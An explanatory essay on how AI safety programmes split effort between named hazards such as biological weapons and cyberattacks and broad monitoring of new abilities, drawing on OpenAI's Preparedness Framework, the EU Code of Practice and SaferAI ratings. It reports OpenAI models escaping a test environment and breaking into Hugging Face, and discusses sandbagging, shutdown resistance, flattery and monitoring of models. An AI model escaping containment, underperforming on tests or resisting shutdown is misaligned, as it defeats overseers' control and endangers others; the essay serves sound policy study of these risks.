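# Dividing AI safety effort between named hazards and broad capability monitoring

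## Named hazards, broad monitoring and general preparedness

AI safety programmes are teams in companies, government institutes and charities that work to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. Most work from a short list of harms, which nearly always includes biological weapons and cyberattacks. Suppose a government institute can fund one more team. The team could test whether new AI models help people make biological weapons, or it could track all the new abilities of these models without deciding beforehand which are dangerous.

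The biological team would know which experts to consult and roughly what a worrying result looks like. The tracking team would have neither advantage, and an institute under pressure can easily end up without such a team. In July 2025 the independent experts who had chaired the drafting of the European Union's safety code for the most advanced AI models complained that scanning the frontier of AI development was "nobody's job" at the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees such models. Urgent deadlines took up the staff's time, they said, and they asked the Commission for a separate foresight unit. Their statement opens the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online edition of the safety code, which is part of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI.

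### The main terms

A *named hazard* is a kind of harm that a programme lists in advance and for which it has, or is building, a threat model, tests and safeguards. Engineers use "hazard" more narrowly. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) cites the international standard, which defines a hazard as a source of potential harm, such as high voltage or a pathogen. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) applies the standard to AI in a chain where the hazard is a model with weapons-relevant capabilities, the event is the release of a weapon, and the consequence is mass injury and death. AI safety programmes tend to put the whole chain under one label, and "named hazard" does the same here.

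An *unlisted risk* is a risk that no item on a programme's list covers, whether or not anyone has thought of it. Many unlisted risks are well known. For example, Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025) describes "structural risks", harms that arise among many people, organisations or AI systems and would not have been prevented by correcting any one of them. It leaves these risks out of its plan on the grounds that each tends to need its own approach and often new norms or institutions, which a developer cannot easily supply. Known risks like these need someone to take them on, while risks that nobody has imagined must first be discovered.

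*Broad capability monitoring* means tracking what AI systems can do, and what they do in use, without first choosing a harm to look for. One observation might be that models can now complete a task they failed at six months earlier. *Open-ended risk identification* is a standing process for finding kinds of risk that are not yet on the list, so the people running it must also consider what harm could follow from such an observation. Ziosi and colleagues describe several techniques that older industries use for this. In a structured what-if exercise, a group goes through each part of a system with prompt words such as "timing" or "amount" and considers what would happen if that aspect went wrong. Fishbone analysis starts with an imagined accident and works back to its possible causes. AI developers can also use open-ended red teaming, in which testers probe a model without a fixed target.

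*General preparedness* is capacity that helps prevent, absorb or respond to harm whatever the hazard turns out to be. Emergency managers build it through what they call the *all-hazards approach*, developing shared capacities for many kinds of disaster instead of writing a separate plan for each. Public health planners do something similar when they prepare for "Disease X", a placeholder for an epidemic caused by a pathogen not yet known to endanger people.

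Monitoring gathers information, while preparedness limits damage. A programme can aim either at one hazard or at hazards in general. The two are easy to confuse because people who distrust lists of named hazards tend to recommend both.

| | Aimed at one hazard | Aimed at any hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Finding things out | Testing whether a model helps a novice make a known pathogen | Tracking new abilities and new patterns of use |
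| Limiting damage | Using AI to patch critical infrastructure before attackers exploit it | A response team that can act on any serious AI incident |

The patching example comes from Shah and colleagues, who call such work societal readiness. This work prepares for a harm that somebody has already named. Open-ended risk identification connects the columns of the table by using findings from broad monitoring to propose new hazards for specific work.

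### What a safety framework contains

A *safety framework* is a developer's published policy on which severe risks it tracks, how it tests for them and what it does when a model reaches a threshold. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, compares twelve of these policies, including those of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Amazon and NVIDIA. The policies' most common threat models concern biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large developers of frontier models to publish a framework, and companies that sign the EU's Code commit to adopting one.

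Each item on a developer's list should have a *threat model*, a stated path from an AI capability, through an actor or a failure, to a harm. Shah and colleagues build theirs by asking what the system can do, what kinds of people might want to exploit it and what those people would do with it. Chin objects to the phrase because "threat" implies an attacker and some AI risks have none. The Code's drafters preferred "risk modelling" because "threat modelling" already has a specific meaning in cybersecurity. "Threat model" remains the usual term in the field, and here it covers accidents as well as attacks.

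The developer uses the threat model to identify which ability to worry about. A *capability threshold* is the level of that ability at which the developer has said it will add safeguards or stop. In the version of OpenAI's framework that METR excerpts, a model reaches the "High" threshold for biology and chemistry when it meaningfully helps novices create known threats, compared with what they could have done with the tools available in 2021. OpenAI commits not to deploy such a model until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk.

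Developers run a *capability evaluation* to find out whether a model has reached a threshold. In Shah and colleagues' procedure, researchers assemble tasks that stand in for the dangerous ability, tie the threshold to a score on those tasks, and try to get the model to score well. If the model still falls short, Shah and colleagues argue that misuse is implausible and that no special safeguards are needed yet. This argument depends on the quality of the attempt, because a tester who gives the model fewer tries or poorer tools than an attacker would have will underestimate what it can do. The Code therefore asks signatories to match the relevant attackers' skill at drawing out a model's capabilities.

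Even a well-run evaluation measures ability, which is only one part of risk. The expected number of successful attacks in a year is the number of attempts, *a*, times the chance that an attempt succeeds, *p*. With invented figures of ten attempts and a one-in-a-thousand chance, *ap* is 0.01. If a model raises the chance to one in a hundred, *ap* rises to 0.1, but if better policing also cuts the attempts from ten to one, *ap* returns to 0.01. An evaluation helps estimate *p*, but it doesn't measure *a* or how many people each success would hurt. Ziosi and colleagues make the same criticism of capability thresholds, which they call a proxy for risk and contrast with the criteria of older industries. American aviation rules hold that failures which would prevent continued safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours, whereas a capability threshold sets no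 limit on how often a disaster happens.

### Four hard cases

The definitions sort easy examples well enough, but several of the most important instruments in AI safety fit them badly. These cases show where the distinction between "named" and "broad" blurs.

**Loss of control.** This term already has legal force. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) notes that it is one of four "specified systemic risks" in the EU's Code, and that California's Senate Bill 53 lists it among the "critical safety incidents" that developers should identify and report. But there is no agreed path from loss of control to harm, or even an agreed definition. The Code describes humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, which could be temporary. The International AI Safety Report, an expert review, adds that there must be no clear path to regaining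 control. According to *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a study of how outsiders might detect such events, a chatbot that gets round one of its guardrails technically counts. The scale that Stix and colleagues propose extends to human extinction. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin (2026) finds that even writers who discuss the subject at length do not first establish what control is. He ties control to setting and achieving goals, and on that reading people have long been able to lose some of it to systems far short of superintelligence.

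These disagreements would change what a new team did first. If loss of control means that a model resists shutdown, the team can test models for that, but if it means institutions gradually coming to depend on systems they no longer direct, no test of a single model will find it. Stix and colleagues recommend limiting where people deploy an AI system, what resources it can reach and what it has permission to do. A programme can adopt these safeguards before it has agreed on how control would be lost.

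A general capability score summarizes how able a model is in a single number, which can hide changes in particular abilities. Under the Code, a developer may treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" compared with an older one, and skip the independent external evaluation it would otherwise need, if, among other conditions, the new model scores no higher on benchmarks of general capability and of the capabilities specific to the risk. But a benchmark covers only the tasks that someone chose for it. The simplest composite score is a weighted average, *S* = *w*₁*s*₁ + … + *w*ₙ*s*ₙ, where each *s* is the result of one test, each *w* is its weight and the weights add up to one. With twenty equally weighted tests, a jump of 40 points on one of them raises *S* by 2 points. A model could acquire an ability that none of the tests measures without changing *S* at all.

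Abilities tend to improve together, so a rising score is some evidence about abilities outside the tests, which makes it partly a broad measure. An institute can use it to detect that something has changed, but could miss a harmful skill that improves independently of the rest.

An incident-reporting scheme is narrower than it looks. It starts from what happened, whatever the cause, but someone has to decide which events to report and how to classify them, using categories that the designers wrote in advance. Under the Code, developers commit to tracking, documenting and reporting serious incidents to the AI Office (Future of Life Institute, *Code of Practice Explorer*). An incident that meets the legal description of loss of control fits an existing category. But if thousands of students gradually stopped being able to write without a chatbot, no single day's events would count as an incident,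 and the harm might never be reported.

The Code's drafters saw a related problem with timing. Information about the events leading up to a serious incident is often scattered, and may be lost or overwritten before a developer recognises what has happened, so they want developers to keep records beforehand. But a developer has to choose which records to keep, and that choice again reflects the harms it expects. Ziosi and colleagues add that public incident databases rely heavily on voluntary reports, which favour events that attract attention over those that are most likely or most severe.

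**A training-compute threshold.** The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk once its training has used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, or basic arithmetic steps. The threshold isn't tied to any particular weapon, attacker or victim. It also differs from capability monitoring because it measures an input to training, and it can miss abilities that a model gains afterwards from better tools or from more computing power in use. The threshold becomes outdated as more models pass it. The chairs of the Code wrote their chapter assuming that its obligations would apply to about 5 to 15 companies, and warned of estimates that hundreds of models would pass the threshold within a few years.

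A threshold of this kind determines who must look for risks without specifying which ones. In the EU, a developer whose model passes the threshold and who signs the Code must then assess four specified risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. The developer must also follow a process for identifying other risks, starting from broad categories such as public health and fundamental rights. Calling the whole Code "named" or "broad" would be misleading, because it combines a trigger that names no hazard, a fixed list of risks and a search for others.

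### Degrees of naming

"Named" is better understood as a matter of degree. At the lowest degree, a risk has only a label. The Code's appendices mention concentration of power and public mental health as examples for developers to draw on when they compile their lists of risks, and a developer can list them without building anything. At the next degree, the programme has a threat model, which commits it to a claim about how the harm would happen that critics can dispute. The third degree adds a test, which could produce an embarrassing result. At the highest degree, the programme has a safeguard ready and a rule for when to use it.

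Biological weapons have reached all four degrees at the leading developers. Loss of control has a label almost everywhere, several rival threat models and some tests. But in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) judge the safeguards against it "vastly underdeveloped" and find that developers mostly describe research directions rather than safeguards. Risks tend to move through the degrees in order, but they can depart from it, as the proposals of Stix and colleagues for limiting permissions show. Rules can also move a risk to a higher degree. The Code requires measurable capability tiers for its four specified risks, but lets developers use different criteria for any other risk if tiers do not suit it.

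How much effort a list of named hazards takes depends on what is done about each one. Adding a hazard to the list takes only a line in a document, but building tests and safeguards for it takes specialists, computing time and years of work. This work could start to compete with other safety efforts.

### Three separate questions

Critics of the short list often say that it deprives other work of resources, that it will soon be out of date and that funders should spend less on it. Each claim needs different evidence and could be true without the others.

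*Crowding out* occurs when a rise in attention or money for one risk causes a fall in attention or money for another. Low spending on unlisted risks does not prove crowding out, because that spending might have been just as low without a list. Work on one hazard may also help against another, which is called *spillover*. For example, testers who learn how to draw out a model's full ability in biology can teach the method to colleagues who work on cyberattacks, so money for the named hazard also helps with other risks.

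Stability is about whether the risks themselves change. Developing safeguards for a named hazard takes time, and the work is useful only if the path to harm is still much the same when they are ready. A list could fail because its threat models describe last year's systems, even if it took no resources from other work. It could also draw money away from a worse risk, even if the listed hazards stayed the same for a decade.

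How to divide the money depends on both answers and on how much the next team would add in each area. An institute with forty people on biological weapons and nobody on broad monitoring faces a different decision from one with two people on each, even if the two agree about every risk.

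## What naming a hazard makes possible

The argument for concentrating on named hazards has three premises:

1. Engineers can design a safeguard only against a threat model.
2. Outsiders can hold a developer to a promise only if the developer has stated a threshold.
3. Most of the expected severe harm from AI lies in hazards that people can already name.

If all three claims are true, a programme that shifts effort away from its named hazards gives up safeguards and accountability to cover a small part of the danger. The claim about where the harm lies is the most important, because a developer could build excellent safeguards and publish exact thresholds for hazards that matter little.

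### Designing a safeguard

The design of a safeguard depends closely on the harm it is meant to prevent. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, a guide to the company's coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, describes safeguards that include training the model to refuse tasks such as stealing credentials, and automated monitors that send suspicious traffic to a less capable model. Neither would hinder someone who wanted help growing a virus. Even within cybersecurity, the design depends on who would do the damage. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has one set of safeguards for malicious users and another for a misaligned model, which acts against its developers' intentions. Vetting customers helps with malicious users but not with a model that misbehaves during internal testing, for which OpenAI lists measures such as restricting what the model can access.

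Events in the summer of 2026 count against this premise. In July, two OpenAI models taking a cybersecurity test escaped from a closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Many of the safeguards OpenAI then built were general. According to *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI isolated untrusted programs from the internet and from one another, and required monitoring whenever its most capable models used tools in training or testing. Such isolation contains a model whatever the model is trying to do. OpenAI concluded that it needed a broader approach that would extend beyond its existing framework.

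A defender of naming hazards can reply that OpenAI's engineers still worked from a description of what could go wrong. They set the monitors to look for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards, and they designed the network controls so that compromising one component would not be enough to open a route to the internet. This reply supports only the weaker premise that a safeguard needs a stated path to harm, and several hazards can share the same path.

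Naming a specific threat also helps a developer decide how much protection to use. OpenAI estimates that its monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors. It extended that monitoring to all tool use by Astra, its next model, once it suspected that Astra had reached a critical level of ability in cyberattacks.

### How OpenAI chooses what to track

In the April 2025 version of its framework, OpenAI starts from the belief that only a limited number of AI capabilities could pose new risks of severe harm. By severe harm it means thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. It then applies five criteria to each capability:

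- *Plausible*: there is an identifiable causal path from the capability to a severe harm.
- *Measurable*: OpenAI can build or adopt tests whose results closely follow the potential for that harm.
- *Severe*: the threat model ends in harm on the scale just described.
- *Net new*: nobody could bring about the same outcome, at that scale or cost, with the tools available before frontier AI, for example those of 2021.
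- *Instantaneous or irremediable*: people would feel the harm at once, or no feasible remedy could prevent it once the outcome had occurred.

A capability that meets all five criteria becomes a *Tracked Category*. OpenAI tests for it before each major release and prepares safeguards in advance. The 2025 list has three: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement.

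A capability that falls short but could still contribute to severe harm becomes a *Research Category*. OpenAI commits to developing threat models for these categories, working on better tests and sharing summaries of its findings where feasible. The five Research Categories include autonomous replication, sandbagging (deliberate underperformance on tests) and nuclear and radiological weapons. Some can still affect a release. For example, if a model might be sandbagging, OpenAI may assume a conservative upper bound on its ability instead of accepting its test score.

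Each Tracked Category has two thresholds. A model at *High* significantly increases the risk of severe harm through existing routes, while a model at *Critical* opens a new kind of route to such harm.

| | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole production cycle without human intervention |
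| Cybersecurity | Automates whole operations against reasonably defended targets, or the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws of all severity levels in many well-defended critical systems, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
| AI self-improvement | Has the effect of giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant | Fully automates AI research, for example by making progress five times faster for several months |

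At the High level, OpenAI must protect the model with tighter security while developing it. For biology and cybersecurity, it must also have safeguards against misuse in place before releasing the model outside the company. At the Critical level, the safeguards must cover development too, and OpenAI promises to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI staff, reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation. The company's leaders decide, and a board committee oversees them.

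Unlike the other criteria, "measurable" depends on the state of testing as well as on the danger. Suppose one hazard has an expected toll of 100 deaths a year and a good test, while another has an expected toll of 1,000 and no test. If they are otherwise alike, OpenAI would track the smaller hazard and leave the larger one in research.

The treatment of nuclear weapons comes close to this. OpenAI put them among the Research Categories partly because it cannot fully study the risk when much of the necessary information is classified. It also cited physical barriers, such as access to fissile material, which make an attack less likely. The secrecy makes a private company poorly suited to run the test, but it is no reason to think that a nuclear attack would do less harm.

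The same preference shapes the thresholds. Developers mostly use capability thresholds because these are easier to measure than risk itself, according to *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

OpenAI could answer that a hazard without a test cannot trigger anything, and that Research Categories exist so that tests can be developed. How well this works depends on how much OpenAI invests in those categories, and the framework commits the company to periodic reviews but sets no deadline.

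### Cybersecurity from listing to Critical

OpenAI listed cybersecurity as a hazard in the first version of its framework, *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, published in December 2023. No model was then close to the capability levels that worry the company now, so the listing did not restrict a release. It did give OpenAI a specific capability to keep testing. During 2025 the company introduced a simulated network for models to attack, replaced challenges that had become too easy and added scenarios. In November 2025 it judged GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to be below the High threshold but expected models to cross it soon.

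GPT-5.3-Codex followed on 5 February 2026. According to the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), OpenAI studied past cyber incidents that caused severe harm and found that each required attackers to find advanced exploits, automate an attack from start to finish, and work consistently enough to spread the damage or avoid discovery. OpenAI used one test for each skill, and GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to reach the required level on all three.

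OpenAI regarded success on the three tests as necessary but not sufficient to show that the model was High, partly because the simulated network had no defenders to notice an intruder and respond. It treated the model as High because it could not rule out the possibility. The precaution changed who could use the model and how. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI held back the full programming access that would let customers automate the model at scale, and created a programme for vetted security professionals.

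On 7 August 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that its model Astra had reached the Critical threshold. It paused internal work on the model wherever that work did not meet stricter security requirements, monitored every use of the model as an agent, and planned tests with government agencies and outside organisations. The threshold did not prompt everything OpenAI did that summer, however. After the Hugging Face break-in, in which Astra played no part, the company also paused some reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks.

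The formal designation came on 1 September, in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra had scored 100% on a test of building exploits from known flaws. Because the model might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 more recent ones, during which Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led trials, it also broke out of a well-defended browser and gained full control of an operating system.

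Astra's designation at the highest danger level in OpenAI's framework led to a delayed and restricted release. OpenAI limited the model's advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers and added monitoring that can stop a task in progress. In the same announcement, it judged these safeguards sufficient for release. OpenAI had begun tightening its controls on the model 25 days before it was sure of the designation. It could act that early because it had already written down what it was looking for.

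### Holding a developer to its word

A published threshold is also useful to people outside the company. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has...*, interviewed critics after the Hugging Face break-in. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode and Tyler Johnson of the Midas Project, a watchdog, compared the models' behaviour with OpenAI's definition of Critical and thought it appeared to match. If they were right, OpenAI was committed to halting development. The company did not answer when Nolan asked whether the models met the definition. Without a published threshold, the critics could still have called the break-in alarming, but they would have had no commitment to cite.

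Johnson also saw how OpenAI might dispute the match, because the definition refers to exploits "of all severity levels" and it was unclear whether the flaws used against Hugging Face would qualify. A similar argument had followed the release of GPT-5.3-Codex in February, when the Midas Project claimed that OpenAI had skipped safeguards against misalignment that its framework required at High. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI replied that the requirement applied only to models that could also act autonomously for long periods, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". The framework's April 2025 text gives each side some support, since the list of safeguards contains the requirement without any condition, while the description of the risk beside it mentions long-range autonomy.

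Exact thresholds would still leave developers some discretion. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because OpenAI rarely specifies how certain it must be that a safeguard works. OpenAI also reserves the right to adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without them, as long as it announces the change and stays more protective than the rival.

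Even a vague threshold narrows the argument. Calvin and Johnson could ask about particular exploits and safeguards, and OpenAI's silence on those points was informative. The threshold's wording also now has some legal weight, because California's law forbids large developers from making misleading statements about their compliance with their own frameworks.

A harder objection is that a threshold need not name a hazard. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* describes a late-2026 proposal by OpenAI that would require developers to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing successive levels of general capability. OpenAI suggested measuring these levels partly by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. Outsiders could also hold a developer to a threshold of this kind.

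They can also act without any threshold. When California sued OpenAI later in 2026, the state's attorney general cited the Hugging Face break-in as one of 80 incidents that he said showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

Supporters of naming can answer that lawsuits come only after an incident, and that a general score could show when a developer should stop but not which safeguard is missing. A developer whose model crosses a biological threshold knows it must block help with pathogens, while one whose model crosses a perplexity threshold still has to work out what has become dangerous. Holding developers accountable before an incident does require a threshold, but naming a hazard is only one way to set it.

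### Testing the worry in biology

Naming a hazard can also help show that a developer was too worried. OpenAI's High threshold for biology specifies the user, the threat and the baseline for comparison, and other developers use similar thresholds. Researchers can design an experiment around a claim this specific.

In July 2025 OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, a model that can carry out tasks on a computer, as High capability in biology as a precaution, without definitive evidence that it had reached that threshold. A laboratory trial of how much AI helps novices, partly funded by the Frontier Model Forum, was already under way. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use leading AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet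 alone. The AI models ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. Over eight weeks, participants worked without instruction on tasks that together model making a virus from its genetic sequence.

The main outcome was whether participants completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four people in the AI group succeeded (5.2%), against five in the internet group (6.6%). The risk ratio, which is the first rate divided by the second, is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is therefore compatible with effects ranging from AI cutting a novice's chance of success by about three quarters to AI making success more than two and a half times as likely.

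The interval is wide because so few people succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 40.4% with AI and 18.8% without. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. They then pooled the data from all five tasks in the study, an analysis they had not planned, and estimated that AI multiplies success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. People in the AI group also tended to get further through the intermediate steps.

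AI may well have helped these novices a little. The trial is better evidence against a very large effect than against a small one. Specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted that 27% of the AI group and 12% of the internet group would finish the core tasks. They overestimated both groups and expected a gap that did not appear.

The trial alone could not show whether a model belongs at High. Its participants had a stocked laboratory, which a real attacker would first have to set up. The internet group used the internet of 2025, whereas OpenAI compares its models with the tools of 2021. Developers have also released several generations of models since the trial. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate.

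A cheaper kind of test produced much more alarming results. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) compared novices on eight sets of computer-based biology problems. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Four of the sets also had scores from experts using the internet, and novices with AI outperformed the experts on three of them.

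Both results can be right, because answering a question about cell culture is different from keeping cells alive. But a developer that relied on screen tests alone would probably have overestimated how much its models help in a laboratory. People tend to favour what is easy to measure when they test for a named hazard, as well as when they choose which hazards to name. Here the threshold was specific enough for researchers to see that the easy test was incomplete and to run the harder one.

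### Where the severe harm lies

It is much harder to test whether the hazards people can already name account for most of the danger. One argument that they do concerns which dangers will come first. Transformer's *AI doesn't need to be general to be dangerous* points out that AI systems have improved unevenly, surpassing people in some areas while lagging well behind in others. If this continues, the first dangers to whole societies should come from systems that are superhuman in one dangerous area and mediocre elsewhere. For example, an expert who wanted to develop a new bioweapon would need a model with strong abilities in biology, but it could be poor at everything else.

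This is a good reason to watch particular domains, but it doesn't show that developers have chosen the right ones. Transformer's examples of harm from narrow abilities include translators losing work and extreme flattery by OpenAI's chatbot model GPT-4o, which may have contributed to several suicides. Neither harm falls under OpenAI's three Tracked Categories.

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, has a different reason to focus on named hazards. In *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, a 2026 essay on the blog Windows on Theory that gives his personal views, he worries that broad restrictions on AI would concentrate power in the few governments and companies still allowed to use the best systems. He therefore wants restrictions "narrowly tailored to address specific measurable risks". His argument applies most directly to limits on who may use AI. Broad monitoring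 of new abilities restricts nobody, so a government could accept his argument and still fund such monitoring.

The same essay contains a serious objection to the claim that named hazards account for most of the harm. Barak guesses that if the arrival of human-level AI goes badly, the result will most likely be a "hot mess" with no single cause. In his example, people blame AI for job losses, public opinion sours, and terrorists use AI in a serious but not catastrophic attack. The US government then panics and restricts new models, the United States and China develop theirs in secret, and one side is tempted to strike first.

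A defender of the list can reply that most of these ingredients already have names, and that preventing the terrorist attack might break the chain. Barak himself expects better technical safety to make such a scenario less volatile. But a label for each ingredient is not a threat model for the combination. The combination would also do badly on OpenAI's criteria, because nobody has a test for it and much of the damage would build up gradually.

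The premise holds if the expected severe harm from hazards people can name, adding up each one's probability multiplied by its size, is greater than the expected severe harm from everything else. The biology trial shows how much work it takes to pin down one factor in this calculation for one named hazard, and the second total includes hazards that nobody has described. OpenAI says it believes that only a limited number of capabilities matter, but it doesn't estimate either total.

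## What happens to risks that are not on the list

OpenAI believes that only a few capabilities matter, so its testing programme leaves out many risks. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (2025) compares the company's framework with the MIT AI Risk Repository, which sorts AI risks into 24 categories. OpenAI's framework gives low priority to testing in 21 of them, although some of these overlap with its Research Categories.

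The number of risks is a poor measure of danger, because 21 minor risks could matter less than a single severe one. Still, a developer needs a reason for leaving out a risk that appears in a public catalogue, and a way to find risks that no catalogue contains.

### How developers scored on unknown risks

Few developers have promised to look for unlisted risks. The most detailed evidence comes from a study by Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI companies' risk management. They scored the safety frameworks of twelve companies that had committed at the 2024 AI Seoul Summit to publish one. Their 65 weighted criteria, adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them, and governing the process.

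On each criterion, a company gets 0% if its framework never mentions the subject, 10% for only acknowledging it and 25% for partly addressing it. The higher scores are 50%, 75%, 90% and 100%. Firm commitments score higher than phrases like "we may consider". Two researchers split the initial scoring, and two others reviewed all the scores for consistency.

The median overall score was 18%. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, just ahead of OpenAI at 33%, and Cohere scored lowest at 8%. A developer that copied the best commitment on every criterion would score 54%, so companies could make up much of the shortfall by adopting one another's commitments.

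The twelve companies offer almost no methods to borrow for identifying unknown risks before release. Nine of them scored 0% on this. Amazon scored 10%, and the Emirati company G42 and NVIDIA scored 7% each. Amazon and G42 indicated that red teaming might reveal new risks, and NVIDIA wrote that it may test for "emerging risks", but none of them described a process designed to discover new kinds of risk.

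These zeros contribute little to the low overall scores. Identifying unknown risks makes up a fifth of the first group of criteria, or 5% of the total, and watching for new risks after release makes up another 1.25%. A company that did both perfectly could therefore gain at most 6.25 percentage points.

Under SaferAI's checklist, a developer would have scored higher by committing to run an internal process for finding unknown risks before it releases a frontier model. It would also state the team's time, resources and access to the model, what expertise the work requires, and why the team has that expertise. Outside testers would run a similar process, which counts for 30% of the item. Either group could look for a new kind of harm or a new route to a familiar one. For example, a model that can take in much more text at once may become better at unfamiliar tasks, which could change the risk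 it poses in an area the developer already tests.

A separate criterion covers what developers do with the findings. If testers found signs of instrumental reasoning, in which a model works out intermediate steps towards a goal, the developer would probably have to revise several threat models. No company scored above 10% on this criterion either.

Developers did somewhat better on new risks that appear after release. Meta scored 63%, mainly because it described periodic threat-modelling exercises and workshops, and promised to design new assessments for any catastrophic outcomes found this way. But Meta would add a new risk only if a model could enable someone to carry out a threat scenario from start to finish, not just part of it.

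Companies also said little about why they left known risks out. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and G42 scored above 10% for explaining their exclusions. Cohere did explain that it omitted nuclear and radiological weapons and self-replicating AI because it found that studies of these risks were limited and used immature methods.

### What the scores can and cannot support

Stelling and colleagues scored written commitments, so a company may do more than its score suggests. Researchers at Anthropic described open-ended red teaming in 2022, but the company got no credit for it because the practice is not in its framework. SaferAI could not tell whether Anthropic still did this work or had tried it once and stopped.

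A company might also have legal reasons to keep such a search out of its framework. California can fine large developers up to $1 million for each violation of their own frameworks. It is easy to show that a developer skipped a promised biology test, but much harder to say whether it searched well enough for risks that nobody had described. A cautious lawyer might advise the company to search without promising to. Conversely, SaferAI could overrate a company's search, because it gives credit for describing a process without checking whether the process is any good.

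The standard is open to dispute. Stelling and colleagues, who call it aspirational, took it from a proposal whose lead author, Siméon Campos, also co-wrote their study. SaferAI also helped G42 write its framework, which came third overall. Other raters rank the companies differently. AI Lab Watch gives Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%, while SaferAI gives them 20% and 21%. But the finding on unknown risks depends less on such judgements, because people can more easily agree that a promise is missing than on how good a promise is.

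Several companies have since revised their frameworks. Google DeepMind and xAI did so during the study, and both still scored 0% on identifying unknown risks before release. Anthropic released the third version of its policy in February 2026, after the scoring closed, so its 0% applies to the May 2025 version. In August 2026 OpenAI said it was rewriting its framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The company once had the kind of process SaferAI was looking for.

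### OpenAI's search for "unknown unknowns"

In the first version of its framework, OpenAI (2023) called its list of risk categories "almost certainly not exhaustive". It promised to search continually for "unknown unknowns", meaning categories of catastrophic risk it had not yet identified.

OpenAI assigned its Preparedness team to watch for new risks and make the case for adding them to the list. The team would send a monthly report to the Safety Advisory Group, the company's leaders and the board. A proposal for a new category would include draft wording and the evidence for and against it, then go through the company's usual review. If a severe risk developed quickly, the team could ask for an urgent review.

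OpenAI was less specific about how the team would search, though it mentioned following relevant research and monitoring how people misused its models. Following research mostly turns up risks that somebody has already thought of, while monitoring misuse finds harms that people have begun to attempt. Neither is a good way to discover a harm that nobody has imagined and that has not yet started.

OpenAI also hoped that its list would give warning of disasters it had not named. The list had four categories at the time: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological threats; persuasion; and model autonomy. OpenAI described them as a minimal set of "tripwires" for any catastrophe it could reasonably envision. For instance, if an unforeseen disaster required a highly autonomous model, tests of autonomy might reveal the danger in time.

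This is a good argument for choosing broad categories, but a weaker one for ceasing to look for other risks, because OpenAI chose the tripwires by thinking about disasters it could already envision. The tripwires would detect other disasters only if those happened to depend on the same abilities.

As far as SaferAI could find, OpenAI did not keep its search for unknown risks in the April 2025 framework. Stelling and colleagues gave the new version 0% for identifying unknown risks, and they cite the earlier process as evidence that the gap "has not always existed". OpenAI announced "a sharper focus on the specific risks that matter most" in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). The new Research Categories let OpenAI list risks it had thought of but could not yet test, which is an improvement on leaving them out, but they do not replace a team whose job is to propose risks missing from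 both lists.

In the same revision, OpenAI dropped persuasion as a tracked risk and did not make it a Research Category. Persuasion returned to an OpenAI list in 2026 as "harmful manipulation", in a document the company wrote to comply with the law.

### The duty to identify other risks in Europe

Providers that sign the EU's Code must assess the four risks it specifies and also look for others. Each provider lists further risks that its model could pose and considers which are systemic. SaferAI's scores create no such obligation. But the provider judges the results of its own search, and one that finds no further systemic risk can claim to have done what the Code requires.

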